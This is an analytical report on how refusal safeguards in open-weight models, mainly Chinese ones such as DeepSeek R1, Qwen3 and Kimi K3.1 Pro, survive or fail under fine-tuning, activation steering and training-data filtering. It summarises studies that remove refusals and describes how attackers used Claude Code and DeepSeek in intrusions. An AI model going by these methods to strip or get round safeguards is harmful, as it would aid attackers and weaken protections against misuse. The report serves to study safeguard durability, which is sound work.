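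A skilled attacker may not need a model that complies easily. The agents used familiar techniques, and Vapor Panda had been breaking into government and other networks since 2021, long before it used AI. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that ARTEX can also connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* describes a group that used Anthropic's Claude Code to move around inside a Taiwanese technology company's network, and a seller of hacking software that used ChatGPT to help decrypt a stolen message database. These attackers got what they needed even though both American companies have stricter safeguards than DeepSeek and can close accounts.

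But refusals can affect which model attackers choose and how much they can do with it. Charles Li of the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 told NDTV that Chinese hackers prefer DeepSeek because it is fairly powerful and has "very low cyber guardrails". He said Western models are in high demand, but attackers need much more effort to get past their safeguards. TeamT5 had recorded no incident involving Kimi K3 by August 2026, which its researchers attributed to the cost of running the model. By TeamT5's count, state-linked groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI for routine work. AI mainly helps such groups work faster and at greater volume, so even a safeguard that only slows each request would reduce the number of targets they can attack.

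## What happens to these refusals when the weights are modified

Tests of unaltered models measure only part of the risk from published weights, so *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for judging open-weight models by the harm they could do after malicious fine-tuning. In experiments on Chinese models, modest changes to the weights removed most political refusals and most misuse refusals. The official line on Chinese politics is harder to remove completely, especially from answers in Chinese.

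### Why refusal training is shallow

Refusal training affects which requests a model answers more than what it knows, so the knowledge from the main training run stays in the weights. Someone who wants a withheld fact about the Tiananmen Square protests or a nerve agent therefore only has to stop the model from refusing such requests.

As a model processes a request, it produces long lists of numbers, and some patterns in those numbers correspond to features of the text. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, describes a 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that a single pattern largely controls refusal. When they suppressed it, models answered harmful requests, and when they added it, models refused harmless ones. However, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) examines 11 patterns that all produce refusals, though of different types. Some lead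 the model to call a request unethical, and others lead it to treat the request as unclear.

Recognising harm and refusing also seem to be separate steps. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) compares the pattern that marks a request as harmful with the one that produces a refusal. In Meta's Llama 2, the two were almost unrelated, with a similarity of about 0.1. A jailbreak can therefore stop the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

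DeepSeek-R1's political refusals are shallow in a similar way. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) collected 10,030 English questions that R1 censored but that three American models did not object to on safety grounds. In 97.3% of cases R1 skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock answer praising China or its government, and in the rest it refused outright. But R1 showed no sign of censorship when asked to summarise or translate 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet. Its training had tied the refusals to direct questions about these subjects.

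Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, studied smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. They found an internal pattern that cuts the reasoning short, and reversing it made the models discuss censored subjects again. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, found that skipped reasoning accompanied 96% of refusals in one of these models. But when they forced that model to skip its reasoning on 100 harmless questions, it refused only three, so the skipped reasoning is more a symptom of the refusal than its cause.

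García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) found in *Refusal Steering* that the refusal pattern in an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model appeared mostly in the later stages of processing. The pattern was spread over many numbers, and the ten largest accounted for only 1.9% of its total strength. This makes clean removal harder, but the researchers still removed most of the model's political refusals.

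### Perplexity's R1 1776

The best-known attempt to remove political refusals from a Chinese model came from Perplexity, an American AI search company. In early 2025, soon after DeepSeek published R1, Perplexity released a retrained version called R1 1776. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, Perplexity's staff identified about 300 subjects that R1 censored, gathered 40,000 prompts about them in several languages with factual answers, and trained R1 further on this material.

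Forty thousand examples is a small dataset that a company can assemble quickly. Computing is a bigger obstacle, because R1 has 671 billion parameters, and Naseh and colleagues said university researchers could not afford to retrain a model of that size. They also questioned whether retraining was worth the expense, since a specially worded prompt got the original R1 to fully answer 97.9% of their censored questions at almost no cost.

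Perplexity tested its retrained model, R1 1776, on more than 1,000 examples in several languages, using human annotators and AI judges to look for evasive or sanitised answers. Naseh and colleagues independently tested the model through Perplexity's API on all 10,030 of their questions and found no refusals or stock answers. They had chosen the questions because R1 censored them, so the censorship rate on these questions fell from 100% to zero.

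*R1 1776*, Perplexity's Hugging Face page for the model, describes its performance on several benchmarks as on par with R1's. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, reading comprehension and mathematics, according to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. None tests knowledge of Chinese politics, the subject on which Perplexity had retrained the model.

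The retrained model may be less accurate than the original on that subject. Naseh and colleagues compared R1 1776's answers to 600 of their questions with answers they had obtained from the original R1 by prompting. OpenAI's o3 judged the original more accurate in 62.5% of cases, and GPT-4.1 did so in 58.2%. In one example, R1 1776 falsely described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a 2008 manifesto for constitutional democracy. R1 correctly traced his activism to the late 1970s and said that he had signed the charter.

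The margin is moderate, the judges were AI models, and the researchers were comparing R1 1776 with their own technique. Still, a model that has learned to answer every question on a subject could plausibly make these errors when it lacks reliable facts.

The refusals can also come back. Rager and colleagues tested a smaller, 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 with software that automatically searches for subjects a model refuses to discuss. The uncompressed version largely kept its retrained behaviour. A compressed copy, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory, again refused questions in line with Communist Party positions. Compression changes each weight only slightly, so Perplexity's retraining had probably suppressed the refusals without removing them. The Hugging Face page for the full-size R1 1776 lists 12 compressed versions, and many people run compressed models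 at home, where a model may not behave as it did in tests on Perplexity's servers.

### What the models know but withhold

Removing a model's refusals cannot reveal facts it never learned. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* measures how much knowledge political training hides. The researchers wrote 90 questions on 12 subjects that Chinese models censor, and listed more than 1,500 facts that good answers could include. They asked a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters each question ten times, and its answers contained 26% of the facts. After they fine-tuned it on general examples of honest behaviour, its answers contained 73%.

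The fine-tuning examples had nothing to do with Chinese politics, so they could not have taught the model the missing facts. The researchers generally got better results with examples generated by the censored models themselves, which rules out a Western model as their source. Most of the facts must already have been in Qwen3's weights.

The false answers do not come from ignorance either. When the researchers showed the models their own false answers as if another model had written them, the models identified the falsehoods almost as well as an uncensored OpenAI model did.

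Fine-tuning for an unrelated purpose can accidentally weaken a model's political censorship. Ordinary chat examples made Qwen3 more truthful about censored subjects, much as harmless fine-tuning data can weaken misuse refusals in experiments Casper and colleagues describe. But fine-tuning on DeepSeek's answers to the same chat questions made Qwen3 less truthful. A company that adapts a Chinese model for customer service could therefore unintentionally change its political answers in either direction.

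None of the methods removed every false answer. The researchers kept only the questions on which another Qwen3 model was least accurate, so the models would do better on an ordinary set of political questions.

### The cost of removing misuse refusals

Misuse refusals are just as easy to remove from small models. Cyberey and Evans gave several models 100 harmful requests, with and without suppressing the internal pattern for refusal. Suppression cut the average probability of a refusal from 0.91 to 0.06 in Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, from 0.92 to 0.11 in a Llama model from Meta, and from 0.94 to 0.02 in a Gemma model from Google. The weakness is therefore common to refusal training, and American models of similar size offer no better protection.

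That experiment left the weights unchanged, but fine-tuning can change them enough to weaken refusals with very little data. *RefusalGuard* (2026) tested several models after fine-tuning them on only ten harmful examples. Google's Gemma-2 with 2 billion parameters then refused fewer than 30% of harmful requests, and attacks on it succeeded more than 70% of the time. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters failed in the same way, so its larger size did not protect it. The paper proposes a safer way to fine-tune models, which is a reason to emphasise the failures of the usual method, but its results agree with the few dozen fine-tuning steps that Casper and colleagues report.

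Data is therefore hardly an obstacle. The computing cost depends on the model's size. The Qwen3 models in the study of withheld facts fit on a single processor, and altering a model that small may cost only tens of dollars. The largest DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM models are expensive to run, which gives them some protection from amateurs but little from a criminal group with a modest budget. Researchers have measured the effects of tampering much less often on these large models than on smaller ones.

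Copies with the refusals already removed are also easy to find. For one test, the researchers who studied withheld facts used Qwen3 models that someone else had altered and uploaded to Hugging Face. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) predicts that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards and identifies highly motivated attackers as the greater concern, but people who download these copies do not need that skill.

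A model that has stopped refusing may still give poor help. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that some fine-tuned models, including small Qwen and Llama models, began to write incoherent text, which safety classifiers can't judge reliably. Counting such answers as harmful overstates the danger, so studies that find an increase in harmful answers should also show that the model can still do difficult work. Many studies of refusal removal report only the increase.

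Modifying the weights also gives little extra help to an attacker who doesn't mention a criminal purpose, since the original GLM-5.2 refused none of CAISI's hacking tasks. It helps more with openly malicious requests, most of which the original refused.

### Whether one alteration removes both

Someone may want a Chinese model to discuss Tiananmen without wanting to remove its refusals to help with fraud. García-Ferrero and colleagues at the company Multiverse Computing tried to remove only the political refusals from Qwen3 models. They changed each model's internal signals while it ran, which leaves the weights unchanged but requires a copy of them. They counted answers that repeated the official line as refusals. To test whether the models still refused harmful requests, they used a public set of 100 that any model should refuse.

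| Qwen3 model and method | Political refusals before | Political refusals after | Misuse refusals before | Misuse refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 billion parameters, best method | 92.4% | 23.8% | 99% | 99% |
| 80 billion parameters, method based only on questions about China | 92.4% | 27.1% | 99% | 82% |
| 4 billion parameters, reasoning model | 81.5% | 34.7% | 98% | 78% |
| 4 billion parameters, ordinary chat model | 89.1% | 32.7% | 99% | 55% |

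The best method used about 5,200 example prompts, including code, mathematics and ordinary conversation, which helped separate political refusals from everything else. After the change, the model's score on a set of engineering questions fell from 76.9% to 67.7%, though it lost only about two points on a programming test.

The small models lost many of their misuse refusals, which the researchers had not meant to remove. García-Ferrero and colleagues suspect that a large model represents different kinds of refusal separately, while a small one uses much the same representation for all of them. Frank found that political sensitivity and harmfulness were almost unrelated in most of the small models he tested. Both could be true, because Frank measured how models recognise a subject, while García-Ferrero and colleagues altered how they refuse. A small model could recognise the two subjects separately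 and still use the same mechanism to decline both.

The results for R1 1776 also suggest that modifying a model's weights can remove one kind of refusal without removing another. Rager and colleagues found that the 70-billion-parameter version still refused requests on cybersecurity, fraud and human trafficking. Perplexity had aimed its training data at political subjects, so a different dataset would presumably have had a different effect.

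None of these studies shows that misuse refusals are more durable than political ones. García-Ferrero and colleagues targeted political refusals, and Cyberey and Evans showed that misuse refusals nearly vanish from a small Qwen model when researchers target those. A fair comparison would give an attacker the same data and computing for each kind of refusal and measure how quickly each failed. *White box attacks on the best open weight model*, a newcomer's informal experiment on Kimi K2.5 with about $650 of rented computing, comes close to this. English political slant fell from about half of answers to 7%, while misuse refusals and political slant in Chinese were more resistant to the same method.

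A general attack on refusals has uneven effects on political control. It can remove outright refusals of both kinds, but a model that no longer declines anything can still give false or slanted answers that repeat the official account. The study of withheld facts supports this. The altered Qwen3 copies were expected to do well on questions that the original always refused, but fine-tuning for honesty was among the most reliable ways to correct the false answers.

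### Whether filtered training data makes political control last

The national standard requires companies to filter politically forbidden material out of their training data. If the filters worked thoroughly, political controls would survive changes to the weights better than any safeguard that consists only of refusal training. This is the best argument for expecting Chinese rules to produce durable controls.

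Most of the facts that Qwen3 hid came out after fine-tuning on unrelated examples, which is evidence against the idea that they were filtered out of its training data. García-Ferrero and colleagues also found that models with high refusal rates still had substantial knowledge of sensitive subjects, including several points of view. They doubt that a company can completely remove a subject from the enormous text collections that modern models need. Filtering could explain the 27% of facts that Qwen3 never produced, but the model might also have failed to learn them because it is small, or still be withholding them.

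Comparisons between models suggest that political refusals come mainly from later training. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, clearly refused only 13 of Naseh and colleagues' 10,030 questions. Alibaba and DeepSeek are subject to the same data rules, so data filtering is unlikely to explain R1's refusals. However, the researchers counted only refusals and stock answers and did not check whether QwQ's answers were accurate. The 70-billion-parameter R1 also refuses some political questions, even though Meta, an American company, did its main training run and DeepSeek only fine-tuned it.

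That same model offers some support for the opposite view. The researchers who studied withheld facts excluded this 70-billion-parameter Llama model, trained on R1's output, from their tests because it gave false answers much less often than R1. They suggested that Llama's uncensored main training might be the reason. If so, the main training data affects how deeply political control takes hold. But DeepSeek's fine-tuning may simply have passed on R1's behaviour imperfectly.

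Abundant material in the training data may have a more lasting effect on a model than filtering does. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues argue that governments influence models by controlling the media from which developers collect text. In two audits, commercial models gave more positive answers about China's institutions and leaders when asked in Chinese than when asked the same questions in English. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which presents a large collection of state media articles, cites a 2026 experiment in which further training on Chinese state media made models more favourable to the Chinese government.

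This kind of slant is spread across many facts and phrases, so an attacker has no single refusal to remove. It also doesn't depend on the national standard, and a foreign company's model trained on Chinese web text will probably pick up some of it.

Even so, a determined developer can probably reduce the slant. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* also cites a finding that small amounts of politically biased fine-tuning data can shift a model's positions, including on subjects the data doesn't mention. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes R1's censorship as neither a thin mask over a neutral model nor a fixed part of its nature. That fits the results of retraining, which removes the refusals almost completely but the slant less reliably.

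R1 and Qwen3 appeared before the national standard took effect, and developers may have filtered the data for newer models more strictly. DeepSeek's report on V4 describes no such filtering. Even much stricter filtering would not protect against misuse if it removed only what the standard forbids. The slant that remains after retraining affects how a model describes the Chinese government but does not hinder anyone who wants help with an intrusion.

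## Removing dangerous knowledge from training data

The national standard requires companies to filter illegal and unhealthy content out of their training data. A developer could use the same kind of filter to remove material that would help someone make a weapon or break into a computer. Among safeguards for models with published weights, this one has the strongest evidence that it survives tampering, though most of that evidence comes from biology. In the autumn of 2026, two Chinese companies, Moonshot and Tencent, said they had removed hacking material from the training data of new models.

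Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place. In a 2023 study of fine-tuning, Jain and colleagues described the result as a thin "wrapper" around abilities that barely change. An attacker can undo refusal training with a few examples of compliance on almost any subject. The same examples help the attacker little if the model was never trained on the dangerous material, because it would be willing to answer but wouldn't know the answer. The attacker would have to teach it the subject, which requires a good collection of documents and a longer training run.

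### The Deep Ignorance experiment

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by training several language models from scratch on different data. The researchers were mainly from UK AISI and EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on the unfiltered dataset. For the others, they removed documents on areas of biology close to biological weapons.

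The researchers used WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test on subjects such as virology and genetic engineering, as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. Specialists wrote the questions so that a good score suggests dangerous knowledge without requiring any. Because a model can score 46% by always choosing the longest of the four answers, the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side.

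To build the filter, the researchers had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 scientific documents that accompany the test, then used software to search all the training data for those terms. About 92% of the training documents contained too few of the terms to need further review. The strict version of the filter removed the rest, which made up 8.42% of the main collection and 9.36% of a smaller, more specialised collection used last in training. In a milder version, a classifier trained partly on expert-labelled documents checked the flagged documents in the specialised collection to separate hazardous papers from ordinary biology, and only 4.96% of that collection was removed. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

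The filtered models did no better than chance on the version of the test without visible options. They did as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

### How much further training the models withstood

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models as someone with the weights might. They fine-tuned each one on two passes through the same 24,453 documents, a total of 305 million tokens and roughly 10,000 steps. At the end, the filtered models still resisted the attack substantially. The best safeguards added to an unfiltered model after training failed more than ten times sooner.

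Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text restored none of the missing knowledge in the filtered models, but it quickly undid the safeguards added after training. A company that adapts a filtered model for its own business is therefore unlikely to weaken the safeguard by accident, which can easily happen with refusal training.

The 10,000-step attack took 17 hours on two processors, which a person could rent for something like a hundred dollars. O'Brien and colleagues think the documents would be harder to obtain than the computing power. WMDP's creators reported spending more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and a collection of dangerous material could be harder still to put together because few people have the expertise. How much of this material an attacker would need is unknown. The expense would be negligible for a state weapons programme but would probably stop a hobbyist.

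The filtered models could still use information given to them in a prompt. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions, each meant to be easy for a non-expert who had read the summary of a particular paper, and the filtered models did well when given the summaries. A second safeguard, which scrambles how a model processes the subject, prevented this, so the two worked better together than either did alone. But when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and gave it the summary, every combination of safeguards failed. They point out that a person who can find the right paper may not need the model much, which limits the harm in simple cases. This is less reassuring when the model can search thousands of papers by itself.

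The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology, on the theory that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than gaps would be to fill. This was not clearly better than filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on the hazardous subject.

### What the study leaves uncertain

The models were small and weak for their size. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on WMDP-Bio, and did not turn any of the models into chatbots. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters. A much larger model might infer some of the missing facts from related subjects, and the researchers leave the effect of scale to future work. They also say their attacks give only a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve.

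Other teams' results depend on what they filtered. Lee and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about removing a capability, with models of up to 500 million parameters and attacks of up to 500 steps. In 2025, Maini and colleagues and, separately, Li and colleagues removed toxic and other harmful text and found that their models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues attacked several of Maini's models with fine-tuning and found that the filtered versions were not consistently more resistant. Casper and O'Brien also wrote much of the review that calls the biology results encouraging and other results mixed, so it is not an independent check on their experiment.

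O'Brien and colleagues explain the difference by distinguishing knowledge from propensity. Insulting someone or agreeing to a harmful request requires no precise information, so a model can pick up the tendency from almost any text. A laboratory method consists of specific facts found in a small number of documents, so filtering out those documents can remove the facts too. This explanation is a hypothesis, but it fits the results so far.

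Some hacking ability depends on specific facts, such as how a particular class of flaw works. But much of it is ordinary programming, patience and skill in reading unfamiliar code, which a developer cannot remove without ruining the model as a programming tool. The attacker's model also usually has access to the relevant material. In ExploitBench, for example, it receives the vulnerable software and the patch that repairs it. This is closer to the test with summaries, where filtering did not help. Filtering is therefore likely to protect less against intrusions than against biological weapons.

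### Training a model to withstand modification

A developer that has already finished the main training run would much prefer a safeguard it could add afterwards. Tamirisa and colleagues proposed one called TAR in 2024. As in the approach described earlier, it attacks a temporary copy of the model and adjusts the original to resist such attacks.

Qi and colleagues (2024) and Che and colleagues (2025) then attacked TAR. According to O'Brien and colleagues, these tests found that TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning, made the model's writing much less fluent and damaged abilities unrelated to the hazardous subject. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their own comparison because it took a lot of computing power to run and was delicate to set up.

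O'Brien and colleagues used circuit breaking instead, which had been the most resistant to tampering in earlier tests. The developer adds small adjustments at several depths of the network and trains them to keep the model's internal signals for harmless text unchanged while making its signals for hazardous text unrelated to the original ones. In a stronger variant, the developer also disturbs the internal signals during training to provoke the unwanted behaviour, and trains the model to behave well anyway. They consider this variant similar to TAR, apart from the form of the simulated attacker.

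In models trained on unfiltered data, circuit breaking worked well as long as nobody changed the weights. It did somewhat better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions and when the attacker put 16 worked examples in the prompt. But it was vulnerable to fine-tuning, even on harmless text. These methods probably fail for much the same reason as refusal training, since the knowledge from the main training run is still in the weights.

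Circuit breaking is easier for the four developers to adopt, but it is more fragile. They could add it to GLM or Qwen in the weeks before a release, whereas filtering of the kind that O'Brien and colleagues tested would have to wait for the next model they train from scratch.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro through its apps and API on 23 October 2026. According to The Indian Express, the company told the press that it had removed cyber-related data from the model's training corpus and reinforcement-learning environments while keeping general coding skills. A reinforcement-learning environment is a simulated task, such as repairing a broken program, in which the model tries different actions and training strengthens those that succeed. Removing cyber-related data from both therefore reduces the model's practice at hacking as well as its exposure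 to text about it.

Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The announcement came about a week after China proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools.

However, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more training after the main run. K3.1 Pro therefore started with whatever K3 had learned about hacking in that run. UK AISI and CAISI had already found that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks.

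The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the hacking content was removed from the reinforcement-learning environments and the mid-training data, a smaller and more selective collection used after the main training run. This is a secondary account, but it fits Moonshot's description of how it made the model.

K3.1 Pro differs from the models in *Deep Ignorance* in the way that matters most for tampering. O'Brien and colleagues filtered both the main training collection and the last one, so their models were never trained on most of the hazardous material. Moonshot withheld further hazardous material from a model that had probably already been trained on plenty of it. The *Deep Ignorance* results therefore can't be used to predict how well K3.1 Pro would resist an attacker, and there is good reason to expect it to do worse.

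### The benchmark scores

Moonshot tested the effect on xdev-bench-hard, an internal benchmark in which a model finds and exploits software vulnerabilities in a controlled environment. The released model solved 81.0% of the tasks, and a similar version trained without the cuts solved 90.5%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives K3's score, 33.3%. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reproduces the scores Moonshot listed for rival models. All of these scores are Moonshot's own measurements.

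Each of the five scores matches a whole number of tasks out of 21, to one decimal place. That would be an unlikely coincidence if the benchmark had, say, 200 tasks, so it probably has 21.

| Model | Score on xdev-bench-hard | Tasks solved, if there are 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, version without the cuts | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, October version | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
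| GLM-5.3 | 57.1% | 12 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |

On that reading, the 9.5-point gap between the two versions of K3.1 Pro is a difference of two tasks. Two equally able models that solved 36 of 42 attempts between them would differ by two or more tasks about two times in three. The cuts may well have reduced the model's ability, since less training normally does, but a test this small can't confirm that they did or show by how much. If the benchmark has 42 or 63 tasks, the evidence is somewhat better but still not strong.

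At face value, the scores imply that the cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19.0%, but reduced its improvement over K3 by only about a sixth, from 57.2 points to 47.7. The released model solves more than twice as many tasks as K3, a difference too large to attribute to chance even with 21 tasks.

Most of the gain in hacking ability must therefore have come from training that Moonshot kept. The company gave K3.1 Pro far more reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields and reports that the model improved in all of them. A model that gets better at reading large programs, running commands and recovering from its own mistakes also gets better at hacking. Removing the tasks labelled as hacking does not prevent this, and a developer that wanted to prevent it would have to give up some of the coding ability it is trying to sell.

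An attacker compares K3.1 Pro with the models already available for download, not with a version that stayed inside Moonshot. K3.1 Pro is a large step up from K3, but whether it improved on every open-weight model depends on the test. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored higher on xdev-bench-hard, which supports Moonshot's claim that K3.1 Pro did not push the frontier forward. Without the cuts, K3.1 Pro would have led that test by one task.

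The public benchmarks are less favorable to Moonshot. On ExploitBench, Moonshot's table lists K3.1 Pro at 74.7% and GLM-5.3 at 54.4%, with no score for DeepSeek. Among closed models, it lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 83.0%, Claude Opus 5.5 at 91.0% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 100%. On ExploitGym, K3.1 Pro scored 20.7%, compared with 15.0% for GLM-5.3 and 42.4% for Astra. Moonshot can fairly say that K3.1 Pro remains behind the best closed models. But "absolute frontier" is a lenient standard for an open release, because it would let a company publish weights almost as capable as the strongest model in the world.

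The standard loosens further over time. When the British and American institutes tested K3 in July, the leading American models averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Three months later, Moonshot reported almost the same score for a model it was about to publish. The two results come from different testers and may not be exactly comparable, but the frontier had advanced enough by then that Moonshot was still behind it.

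### Whether an attacker could restore the lost ability

Moonshot published the weights on Hugging Face on 4 November, its promised deadline. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release the next day. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the licence allows users to modify and fine-tune the model. Its main conditions concern large businesses that sell access to the model or build it into popular products.

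The scores of 81.0% and 90.5% are for two models as Moonshot trained them, and don't show how much further training would close the gap. Anyone with enough hardware could test this by fine-tuning the released weights on hacking exercises, measuring the score every few hundred steps, and doing the same with the original K3. If K3.1 Pro reached 90% quickly, the cuts would have provided very little protection. The test should continue past 90%, because Moonshot's other version had only the hacking material that happened to be in its training data. An attacker who trained the model only for hacking might do better.

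The main obstacle is the size of K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 104 billion of them active at any one time. The full weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, and even a heavily compressed copy needs about 1.4 terabytes, far more than a single consumer graphics card can hold. Fine-tuning the whole model takes much more hardware than running it. These requirements keep out most individuals, but they would do so even without the cuts to the training data.

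Limited access to training material offers less protection against hacking than against biological misuse. Security researchers publish detailed accounts of flaws and how to exploit them, along with practice exercises, because defenders learn from them, so an attacker would not have to commission a $200,000 dataset. Software can also check whether an exploit worked, so reinforcement learning on hacking tasks doesn't need an expert to mark the answers, whereas a biology experiment needs a laboratory.

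Many attackers would not bother with any of this, because the released model already solves 81.0% of the tasks and restoring Moonshot's unrestricted version would add at most 9.5 points. Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material is "a good balance between cost and effectiveness, but it's not perfect". That seems right for a model trained from the beginning without the material, but for K3.1 Pro the measure, though cheap, was probably less effective than Li suggests.

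### Tencent's Hy4

Tencent, the developer of the messaging app WeChat, applied a broader restriction to its Hy4 model, released on 4 November. It limited the model's cybersecurity training to defensive work, such as finding software flaws and helping to repair them. According to The Straits Times' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*, the subjects Tencent filtered out include exploit development, reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) and penetration testing (breaking into a system with the owner's permission to find its weak points).

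Defenders and attackers both have to find a flaw before they can act on it, so a model trained to find flaws has learned the first step of an attack. Tencent's filter can only withhold the second step, which is turning the flaw into a working attack. That step is still worth withholding, because a model can fail at it. UK AISI and CAISI found that K3 could often make some progress with a flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine but never managed to run its own code on the target. The filter also makes the model less useful to defenders, because professional security teams use reverse engineering and penetration testing every day.

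Sunil and Baptista report in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* that Tencent's own security specialists tested Hy4 and found no sign that it posed higher risks in helping people break into software or get around protections. Tencent also concluded that Hy4 could not make harmful biological experiments meaningfully easier. The Reuters article gives no scores, and "higher" could be relative to Tencent's previous model, rival open models or a search engine. Moonshot's comparison is small, but outsiders can do the calculation themselves.

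At launch, Tencent had published neither Hy4's weights nor a safety report. It said it would later release both together, and Berliner Zeitung's *Tencent Hy4* expected the weights to be available to download within days. The report will be more useful than the announcement if it describes the filter and compares Hy4 with an unfiltered version. Results after fine-tuning would make it more useful still, since Tencent's tests of the unaltered model are little guide to how it would behave after someone trained it on the missing material. Hy4 has 770 billion parameters, a little over a quarter of K3.1 Pro's total, so more people have the means to retrain it.

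The biggest open question about Hy4 is when Tencent filtered the training data. If it removed the offensive material before the main training run, Hy4 would be a far larger test of the approach in *Deep Ignorance* than any O'Brien and colleagues could afford. If it filtered only the data for later training, Hy4 has the same weakness as K3.1 Pro. The jump in size from Hy3, the previous model, which had 295 billion parameters, suggests a new main run, which would at least have given Tencent the chance to filter the data first.

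Neither Moonshot nor Tencent mentions biology in describing what it removed, although biology is the subject on which researchers have the best evidence that filtering works. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, told an audience in Hong Kong that models would soon be capable enough in biology and hacking to do harm. In Moonshot's table, K3.1 Pro scores 80.6% on BioMysteryBench, about level with the leading American models.

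### Whether content filtering prepares companies for misuse filtering

The filtering that Chinese developers already do for the national standard could plausibly be extended to dangerous knowledge. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* was a list of terms followed by a classifier, and the standard includes both among the methods a company can use. A company that has gone through filing also has labellers, sampling procedures and a keyword list that it updates every week. To add virology, it would need a new list of terms and some new examples for the classifier, and could then run the new filter along with the existing one. Running it would cost very little compared with training.

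Companies that filter training data for the authorities have also accepted that some material should be left out of a model, even if the model becomes a little worse. American developers had to reach that view on their own. If officials ever added hazardous science to the list of 31 risks, every company that has filed with regulators would have the systems to comply.

Experience with content rules probably helps companies build data filters, but the engineering is not the main obstacle. A small team built the *Deep Ignorance* filter and ran it on hundreds of billions of tokens in about a day and a half on 80 processors. Any company able to train a frontier model could do the same without experience of censorship. The difficult parts are deciding which documents are dangerous, accepting the loss of capability, and filtering early enough. Experience with content rules helps little with these.

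Content rules and misuse filters cover different material. A trained labeller can recognise text that incites subversion or spreads obscenity, but it takes a specialist to separate a dangerous virology paper from thousands of harmless ones, because the dangerous paper is also respectable science. O'Brien and colleagues relied on experts' labels for that. The companies can identify dangerous hacking material more easily because several have security teams who know the subject, as Zhipu's work on GLM-5.3 showed. Those teams came from the security business, though, and not from content moderation.

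Success at filtering out content that the Chinese standard forbids may not predict success at filtering out dangerous knowledge. Much of what the standard forbids, such as promoting violence or discrimination, resembles the toxic text in the experiments by Maini and Li, where filtering did not produce lasting safeguards. For political facts, the companies' results are unimpressive, since most of what Qwen3 withheld was still in its weights. Whether Alibaba's filters missed the material or the company never tried to remove it thoroughly, the result does not suggest much practice in keeping knowledge out of a model.

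The standard's tests also could not detect the problem. WMDP's 24,453 hazardous documents would be about one in ten thousand in a collection of 250 million, so the minimum manual sample of 4,000 items would probably contain none of them. The software check would pass the collection even if it recognised every one, because they amount to 0.01% and the limit is 2%. These limits suit material that does harm in proportion to how common it is. But a few good papers on a dangerous technique can teach it, so a misuse filter has to look for rare documents and accept many false alarms, as the strict filter did when it discarded more than 8% of the main collection.

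The adversaries differ as well. A content filter has to satisfy officials who type questions into an unmodified model and cope with users whose accounts the company can close. To guard against misuse of published weights, a company has to plan for someone who owns a copy and has time to add whatever the company left out. The filing process gives its staff no experience with that kind of opponent. They would get it only by attacking their own models with fine-tuning, which the standard doesn't call for.

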